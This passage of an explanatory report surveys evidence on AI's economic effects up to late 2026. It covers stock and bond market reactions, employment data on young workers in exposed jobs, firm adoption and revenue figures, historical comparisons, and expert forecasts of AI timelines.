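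Profits for the sector as a whole did not fall in 2026, although share prices had implied that they would. But when a company is valued at 15 times a steady annual profit, next year's profit makes up only about 6 percent of that value, and the rest depends on later years. Salesforce's strong earnings helped start the sector's recovery, yet investors still valued the company at far less than in January. Jose quotes a strategist who expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat. Even without a sudden loss of profits in 2026, a slower one could still justify the sell-off.

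According to a Barclays banker quoted in udn, few software companies were listing their shares or selling new ones. This is a faint sign of the loss that Schumpeter's argument about large profits suggests, since some useful programs may never get funding if the slowdown continues. But the slowdown could equally mean that investors have found better uses for their money.

### One Monday in February

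Citrini Research published its memo on a Sunday, and the S&P 500 fell by about 1 percent the next day, 23 February. The memo was not the only cause. Over the weekend, President Trump had said he would raise a new tariff on most imports to 15 percent, after the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs. IBM's shares fell by about 13 percent after Anthropic said that its coding agent could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM's machines.

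The index as a whole moves by 1 percent on many ordinary days, so the best evidence that the memo mattered comes from two companies it discussed by name, American Express and the delivery company DoorDash. Both fell sharply that day, and COBOL probably doesn't explain DoorDash's fall because it has little to do with meal delivery. But the memo was fiction and contained no new facts about either company. If it moved their prices, investors either became convinced of a danger they could already have thought of or expected others to sell.

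### When cheaper AI hurts its suppliers

Faster AI progress can also hurt the companies that supply AI developers. On 27 January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, almost $600bn, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of the base model it was built on cost less than $6m, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

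Whether more efficient AI reduces spending on chips depends on how much demand grows as the cost of each task falls. If each task needs only a tenth as many chips and customers run five times as many tasks, spending on chips halves. If they run twenty times as many, it doubles. Nvidia's revenue grew by more than 60 percent in the following financial year, and its shares were back at a record by June 2025, so the investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong about the next year or so. Even if they had been right, AI users would have gained from the lower cost, and Nvidia's share price would not have reflected that gain.

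Chip shares fell again in November 2026. On 1 December, Nvidia's were about 34 percent below their October peak, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The newspaper links the fall in AI shares to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, to worries about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other's purchases, and to the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, which investors feared would bring new limits on data centres. None of these reasons implies that AI had become less capable. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, INTC, MU, AMD Chip Stocks Rip Higher* mentions another possible cause, that investors sold other shares to buy Anthropic's.

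Anthropic was still private in the spring, when its tools helped to drive down software shares. While it was private, stock indexes included the software companies' losses but reflected Anthropic's gains only through the stakes that listed companies such as Amazon owned. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, and its shares traded at about $111 on 1 December. Despite the losses among software companies, the S&P 500 was up about 8 percent for the year at the start of December.

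### The market fall of the 1970s

A few economists think the same gap between old losses and new gains explains one of the US stock market's worst periods. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of all listed US shares fell from 113 percent of a year's output in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974, and stayed there for ten years. Investors paid $19.50 for each dollar of current profit at S&P 500 companies at the end of 1972, and $7.50 two years later.

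*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that investors saw the computer age coming and expected it to ruin many of the large firms of the day. The winners were not yet on the stock market; Microsoft, for example, listed only in 1986. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) puts this argument into a model in which new equipment makes old equipment worthless after a delay, but the old equipment's value falls immediately because investors know what is coming.

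By 1996 the market was worth 132 percent of a year's output. Companies that had already been listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. An investor who had bought the whole market in 1968 and never added to it would have missed most of the gains, which is the risk that Gârleanu and his co-authors describe. US output rose substantially over the ten lean years, despite several recessions.

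Jovanovic argues that the rise in oil prices that began in late 1973 does not explain the fall in share prices, because oil was too small a part of most firms' costs and shares in industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. An oil shock should also have hurt current profits more than later ones, raising share prices relative to current profits, but that ratio collapsed. The shares that fell most were in industries that relied heavily on information technology. Households also saved less, as they would if they expected to be richer later. Small companies' shares did almost four times as well as those of the S&P 500 between 1974 and 1982, perhaps because large firms resisted the new technology.

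That explanation is plausible, but it requires investors to have had a lot of foresight. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, and the stock market's value had been falling relative to output since 1968. Inflation, which passed 12 percent in 1974, is another possible cause. Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that investors undervalued shares because they discounted profits at interest rates raised by inflation but forgot that inflation would raise profits too. Households may also have saved less because inflation was eroding their savings. With only one such episode to study, economists can't easily separate these causes.

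If the computer explanation is right, a fast technology can halve the value of the stock market for a decade without shrinking the economy. That period might be shorter with AI. Microsoft was 11 years old when it listed its shares, and Anthropic was about five. Several of the largest listed companies also own AI models, chips or stakes in AI firms, so index investors already hold some of the likely winners.

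### Why the winners' shares can fall too

Even investors who pick the right technology may lose money after it succeeds. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain why in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While only a few small firms use it, investors can limit their risk by owning many other companies, so they don't demand a much higher return. Good news then pushes up the small firms' share prices. If the news stays good, the whole economy adopts the technology, and a disappointment would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can't spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, and share prices fall.

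For example, a share that earns $10 a year is worth $150 to investors who want a return of 6.7 percent. Good news raises its expected profit to $12 and its price to $180. If investors then demand 9 percent, the price drops to $133, although expected profits haven't changed. Afterwards the rise and fall look like a bubble, but investors could not have predicted the fall, because they didn't know whether the technology would spread. Pástor and Veronesi find support for the model in the spread of American railways from 1830 to 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005.

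The rise and fall are largest when a technology is very uncertain and spreads fast, and both would be true of AI in a sudden take-off. Shares in AI companies could therefore crash during one. But their prices could also stay high if investors buy them as insurance against losing their jobs, as in Chen's model.

In early December 2026, investors valued the S&P 500 at about 17 times the next year's expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023. The Business Times attributes this to doubts about whether AI profits will keep growing, but the multiple would also fall if investors required a higher return.

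### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish consider share prices a poor guide to a take-off in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Faster growth raises profits, but it may also raise the rate at which investors discount them, and the risk of extinction lowers the value of any share. They propose watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead.

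People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. People who expect everyone to be dead in ten years have no reason to save for that date either. In both cases lenders become scarce, so borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + γ × g + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. γ (gamma) measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, a ten-year loan would carry roughly these rates:

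| What people expect over the next ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Consumption grows by 2% a year | 3% |
| The same, but with a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | 3.8% |
| Growth certainly jumps to 30% after five years | 17% |
| Growth of 2%, with a 10% chance of extinction within the ten years | 4.1% |
| Consumption falls by 2% a year for five years, then grows by 2% | 1% |

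If investors were sure of a sudden take-off, they would push interest rates obviously high. A 10 percent chance of one adds less than a percentage point, which is easy to confuse with the effect of ordinary changes in policy or inflation. The last row is the most relevant to the fear of economic loss. A long slump lowers interest rates, so investors who expected AI to cause either a boom or a slump might leave rates about where they were.

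Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were high, growth tended to be faster over the next 10 to 20 years. Because these periods overlap, the data contain fewer independent observations than they appear to, but Chow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. None of these countries has ever grown by 30 percent a year for long, so the test relies on the link holding far outside past experience.

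In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. On 2 December 2026 the US government's ten-year bonds yielded 5.08 percent before inflation, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), compared with about 3.7 percent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If investors expect inflation of 2.5 percent a year, the real rate is about 2.5 percent, far below what certainty of explosive growth would require. The rise also has more ordinary explanations, since traders expected the US central bank to raise its own rate the following week and attacks on shipping were keeping oil expensive.

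### How bonds react to new models

Changes in interest rates around AI news are easier to attribute to AI than the overall level of rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields, the returns investors get from holding the bonds. It compares yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the new models had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

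To check whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and compared the results. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates gave a result as strong as the real one about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. Over a window of 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

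They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer, and hardly changed around the other 13, when forecasters moved it further away. The fall around good news also appeared when they analysed each of the three years separately, though those estimates were less precise. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed this pattern.

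Under the standard formula, the result would mean that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 percentage points, most of the US economy's usual growth of 2 percent a year. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

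Yields could also fall because AI makes government debt safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, three finance economists question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. If AI raises growth, it also raises tax receipts, so the government is more likely to repay its debts in full and can borrow more cheaply. But insurance against a US default should then also have become cheaper around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of that.

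Another explanation is that the gains from AI are shared unequally. If the owners of AI companies become much richer while the people who buy government bonds expect lower wages, the bond buyers save more and yields fall, even though total output is growing. The newsletter publisher Blockworks reports that the economist Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Yields could also fall if the owners save most of their gains.

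A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, the wealth people hold when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control afterwards, so everyone races to build up wealth beforehand and interest rates rise. Two reasonable models by the same economist therefore imply opposite movements in interest rates.

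The kind of growth also matters. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later, but if it brings new products, such as a treatment that slows ageing, they may want to save more to afford them. A person who fears extinction might also keep saving, because the savings will be useful only if she survives.

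Company investment points towards much more growth than bond yields do. The five largest US technology firms spent $380bn on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and infer from the spending how large a productivity boom investors must expect. But a company may spend heavily to take profits from its rivals, as in Aghion and Howitt's model, so each firm's investment could make sense even if total output grew far less than would be needed to justify their combined spending.

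Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that bond buyers care who gets the gains. The maker of an open model has less power to charge for it, so more of the benefit may go to ordinary households. That is only one possible explanation, because the open models came from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, which may have surprised investors in other ways.

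## What data on jobs, firms and output show

Unlike share prices, statistics on jobs, firms and output record what has already happened, usually some months late. If AI were mainly destroying value, output would fall, or many workers and machines would sit idle for years. If AI were mainly reallocating value, some workers and firms would lose while others gained, and total output would hold steady or rise. A gradual take-off would bring small gains at first, spreading from firm to firm. Most of the evidence up to late 2026 fits a mild form of both reallocation and gradual gains, which can happen together.

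US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and unemployment fell to 4.1 percent. *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media, reports these official figures and credits AI with "a genuine economic boom".

Much of that boom comes from building AI rather than using it. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft equalled 2.3 percent of US output in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 percent in 2025. Not all of this spending adds to US output, because statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $10bn on a data centre, including $6bn on imported chips, US output rises by only $4bn. Imports of large computers,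 a category that includes most AI chips, recently reached an annual rate of over $500bn, up from $200bn a year earlier.

An economy that depends on this spending could also shrink if AI disappoints. Common Dreams' *A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario* describes a scenario from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which an AI-driven market crash and high energy prices together lower world growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027. The loss would come from AI earning too little, which is the opposite of a sudden take-off.

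### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

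Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, so AI has not caused widespread job losses there. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

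Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The declines were largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment held steady or grew where people mainly use AI as a helper. Base pay hardly changed.

The shortfall is serious for the people affected but small relative to the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7 percent of the jobs in ADP's data, and just over half of those jobs are in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and none of those affected found other work, the loss would be just under 1 percent of all jobs.

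Firms are adjusting through hiring, which also suggests that the change is still fairly slow. If people stay in an occupation for 30 years on average, about 3.3 percent leave each year. If employers then stop hiring, the occupation shrinks by 29 percent in ten years without any dismissals. For it to shrink that much in two years, employers would have to dismiss more than a fifth of the original staff. A sudden take-off would therefore probably cause a jump in layoffs, and in October layoffs were still low, even in office work.

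### Did AI cause the gap?

The Harvard economist David Deming doubts that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says the fall started about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that only 3.7 percent of US firms used AI in September 2023, when graduates had already been losing their advantage in the job market for years. Young people without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, yet EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that their unemployment rose too. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also think the "canaries" diagnosis is flawed.

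Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several of these explanations. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. Each row compares occupations that are similar in the characteristic listed.

| Researchers compare occupations with similar | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
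|---|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Amounts of remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Shares of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Remote work and interest rates explain little of the gap in these data, but education explains at least half. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt jobs that need a degree. But AI is also good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates could remove part of AI's own effect.

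Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises studies that disagree about AI's effect on employment. One found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but no link between that pattern and whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. A third study attributes the drop in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale, which uses the government's monthly household survey, found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. The gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

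AI can't have caused a decline that began before companies had it. It more plausibly explains the widening since mid-2025, because far more firms were using AI by then and interest rates had peaked long before. The job market for graduates is weaker but has not collapsed. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) reports unemployment of a little over 5 percent among graduates aged 22 to 27, and a widening gap between their rate and that of graduates of all ages.

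Layoffs at technology companies are ambiguous as well. In October Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, over a quarter of its workforce. Some observers thought it needed the money for chips. If so, it made the offer to fund spending on AI, not because AI could do these employees' jobs.

### Wide adoption, shallow use

Estimates of how many firms use AI range widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to report that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The bureau changed its method late that year, so the rise from 3.7 percent is only a rough guide. Gowder's summary of the note says that over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, conducted between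 November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69 percent of businesses used AI. Yet the OECD finds that fewer than 10 percent of people use generative AI for work every day.

These numbers can all be right. If one company with 900 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not, only 10 percent of firms use it, but that one company employs 91 percent of the workers. A firm also counts as a user even if one manager occasionally asks a chatbot to edit an email. Yotzov and colleagues, who analysed the survey of executives, found that more than 80 percent of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent and raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The productivity gain would add less than half a percentage point to growth each year, which would be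 hard to see in national figures that can move by more than a point from one quarter to the next.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, also describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. That sounds better for workers than layoffs, although some of the higher demand may have come from rivals' customers.

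Software shows that a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Testing, design and deciding what to build may have limited releases, much as human review of code does inside AI companies. If users don't download more programs, some of the new ones may only be competing for the same customers, which is the business stealing that Aghion and Howitt described.

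Firms that already use AI are using it much more. Among 85,000 customers of the payments company Ramp, the share paying Anthropic has barely grown since July. But customers who were already paying Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. A count of adopters would not show this increase, so adoption could seem to stall while AI took over much more of the work at a minority of firms.

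In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) see small effects overall. They find some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. US productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. The clearest cost to people outside the AI industry so far is higher prices. Data centres have made memory chips and some other goods expensive enough to raise overall inflation. Much of the buyers' loss is a transfer to the chip makers.

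### AI revenue and the gains that national accounts miss

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than anything in the national statistics. Anthropic took in $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6bn in the second and $1.4bn a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59bn (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026). An unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10bn, nearly 50 percent more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The two companies have counted revenue differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

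Revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI has become less steady. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not risen for two months. But slower revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean customers benefit less. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters, and its customers kept that money.

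Exponential View, a research publication, estimates that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345bn in October, 4.2 times the rate a year before. That is about 0.3 percent of world output. The estimate also suggests that little of today's AI use directly replaces workers. In the earlier example, $10 of AI replaced a clerk who earned $100. If all AI revenue replaced wages at that ratio, AI would already have displaced about $3.5 trillion of wages a year, and job statistics would show it. Most customers must be using AI to help their staff, to do work that nobody did before, or to replace something much cheaper than a full-time employee.

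Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans about $97bn of it in 2024, when the leading AI companies earned roughly $7bn from generative AI in the United States. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, which they multiplied by 12 months and some 82 million users. People are not very good at answering such questions, so the total is rough.

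National accounts miss most of this because they value a product at its price. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but only about 100 million pay. If the other 1.1 billion valued it at $5 a month, their surplus would be $66bn a year, more than OpenAI's annual rate of sales. The accounts would include only what advertisers paid to reach them. When a firm buys AI, the accounts treat it as an input to what the firm sells, so it adds to output only if the firm sells more or better products.

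As in the example of the software firm, a small fall in measured output would not prove that AI had destroyed value. But the $97bn surplus from free chatbots was only about 0.3 percent of US output in 2024, so it could make up for a slight fall in measured output but not a depression. The surplus also isn't income, so a translator who has lost her earnings can't use it to pay her rent.

### Stanford's signs of a take-off

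The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) also follows 12 data series that should move if AI is transforming the US economy. It builds on a list of indicators that Nordhaus proposed in 2021. For each series, the lab fits a statistical model to data up to 2019, simulates many possible later paths, and checks where the latest one-year average falls among them. An average higher than 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one higher than 80 to 95 percent counts as mild evidence. An average in the lowest 20 percent counts as evidence against transformation.

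| Evidence of transformation, 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Share of income going to owners of capital; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in output per hour; growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain); growth in energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its supply chain |

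In May, three series had been in the mild range and seven in the neutral range. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If nothing unusual were happening and the 12 series were unrelated, two or three would still reach the mild or strong range by chance. Six did, but several of them measure similar things.

The two strong ratings are also weaker than they sound. The lab's simulations assume that trends went flat after 2010, so a series that kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. This applies to both the capital share and the share of software and research, which the lab says are continuing long upward trends. Output and productivity, which matter most for living standards, have not moved.

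The tracker can't detect destruction, because the lab designed it to detect explosive growth. A crash like the one in the Citrini memo would lower output growth, which would count as evidence against a transformation. None of the 12 series measures unemployment, bankruptcies or idle equipment. The lab also leaves out gains that national accounts miss, because regular estimates are hard to find, though it plans to add them.

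### What two earlier changes cost

The China shock is the best-studied recent case of fast displacement. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared parts of the United States whose industries faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports. With two colleagues, they estimated that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2 percent of the total. Other economists, using a model of the whole economy, estimated that it eliminated about 550,000 factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 and left the country as a whole about 0.2 percent better off.

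The losses lasted much longer than the shock. China's gains in the US market levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the hardest-hit areas still had lower employment and lower incomes than similar places. For every 100 factory jobs an area lost, about 86 fewer residents were employed. Few of them moved away. Autor and his co-authors think that many areas ended up poorer in absolute terms, even after accounting for cheaper goods. Estimates of the net national effect are slightly positive or slightly negative, depending on the method, but some towns suffered losses for at least a decade.

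The comparison with AI holds only in part. The damage from imports was worst in places with few graduates and one dominant industry, whereas many office workers live in cities with many kinds of employers, which should make it easier for them to find new work. But Chinese imports did not compete with nurses, cooks or accountants, while AI may keep spreading into the jobs that displaced workers would move to. It is also hard to tell how much of the damage came from speed and how much from concentration, because nobody observed the same imports arriving slowly. Autor and his co-authors found similar effects from the decline of coal mining, which took decades.

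Early industrial Britain shows that slow change can be costly too. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated how output per worker and real wages grew:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30 percent higher in 1840. They lagged behind for longer than most people's working lives. Workers in some trades did far worse than average. Power looms cut the pay of cotton handloom weavers by more than half, and their number fell from around 240,000 to about 40,000 by 1850.

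Output per worker grew by only about 0.6 percent a year before 1840, so overly fast growth can't have caused the pause in wages. Allen argues that the new machines required a lot of capital, which people could save only slowly, so its owners earned high profits until it became plentiful, and then wages rose. Korinek and Suh's race between automation and the accumulation of machines works similarly. But war with France, poor harvests and a fast-growing population also held wages down, and other historians think wages began to rise sooner. Investors today can raise money for data centres far faster than British mill owners could for factories, which might shorten such a pause, but much faster automation could lengthen it.

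### What the figures cannot yet detect

These data cannot rule out a sudden take-off in the near future. In the simple calculation where AI output triples every year, total output grows by only about 2 percent four years before the first year in which it doubles. US growth of 2 to 3 percent is consistent with that path, and also with one on which AI never has much effect. Delays also make a take-off harder to detect early. The ADP study published in August covers hiring up to June, and companies take time to change their staffing after a new model appears, so its results mostly reflect models from 2025 or earlier.

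The figures also often miss jobs and firms that were never created. Layoff counts don't include graduates who never get a first job in software, or start-ups that couldn't raise money because investors preferred AI companies. Funding for US AI start-ups has risen sharply, while funding for other US start-ups has stagnated. Some of the firms that went unfunded would have failed anyway, and nobody knows what the others would have produced.

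Cuts in junior hiring may have their largest effect years from now, because experienced programmers and accountants learned much of their trade in the kind of beginner's job that firms now fill less often. There will be too few experienced people to do senior work unless AI can do it by 2036, and employment data from 2026 can't show whether it will be able to.

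## What experts and forecasters expect

Figures on jobs and output can't yet be used to tell whether a take-off is coming, so much of the debate rests on what informed people expect. Some surveys cover how fast AI will improve, and others cover how it will affect the economy. A person's answer to one question poorly predicts their answer to the other.

### How fast AI will improve

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The two organizations asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in general forecasting contests, whether AI progress would triple in speed.

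The question used "effective compute", which combines larger computing budgets with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

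METR also asked the superforecasters and experts how they would answer if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent. Only 18 people responded, so a few different answers could have changed these medians. The forecasts may also be out of date, because the 2024 speedup on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the later one at Anthropic would together be more than a threefold acceleration. But the later speedup covers only one company, and the pace would have to last for two years.

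The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, executives, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

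Under this definition, a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI. Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts, uses a different test. Its "first general AI system" must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, do well on exam questions and coding problems, and assemble a model car. It doesn't have to outperform professionals at their jobs. In late July 2026, the forecasters' median date was October 2032 for this system and August 2028 for a weaker version without the assembly task.

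The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the same people answer. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast for when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every occupation, it was 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then surge. In April 2026 its forecasters estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the group's model, in which AI does 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. If that date and the panel's median for AGI were both right, AI would do nearly all AI research for 18 years before it matched strong professionals in every field, which would imply severe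 bottlenecks.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, the leading model released that month, reached less than four. The post concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. Six months later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so that progress may have come only about half a year late.

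The FRI panel expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model was known to complete with 80 percent reliability took people 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the progress that the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

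The median expert also expected this horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030. Going from just over three hours to eight would take less than one and a half doublings, or about ten months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or given the trend little weight.

Christiano also underestimated AI when he gave it low odds of winning an Olympiad gold medal, so forecasters have recently underestimated AI's test results more often than overestimated them. Nobody has a comparable track record on AI's economic effects, because most of those forecasts are for 2030 or later.

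### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. Just two of the economists came from the survey's group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

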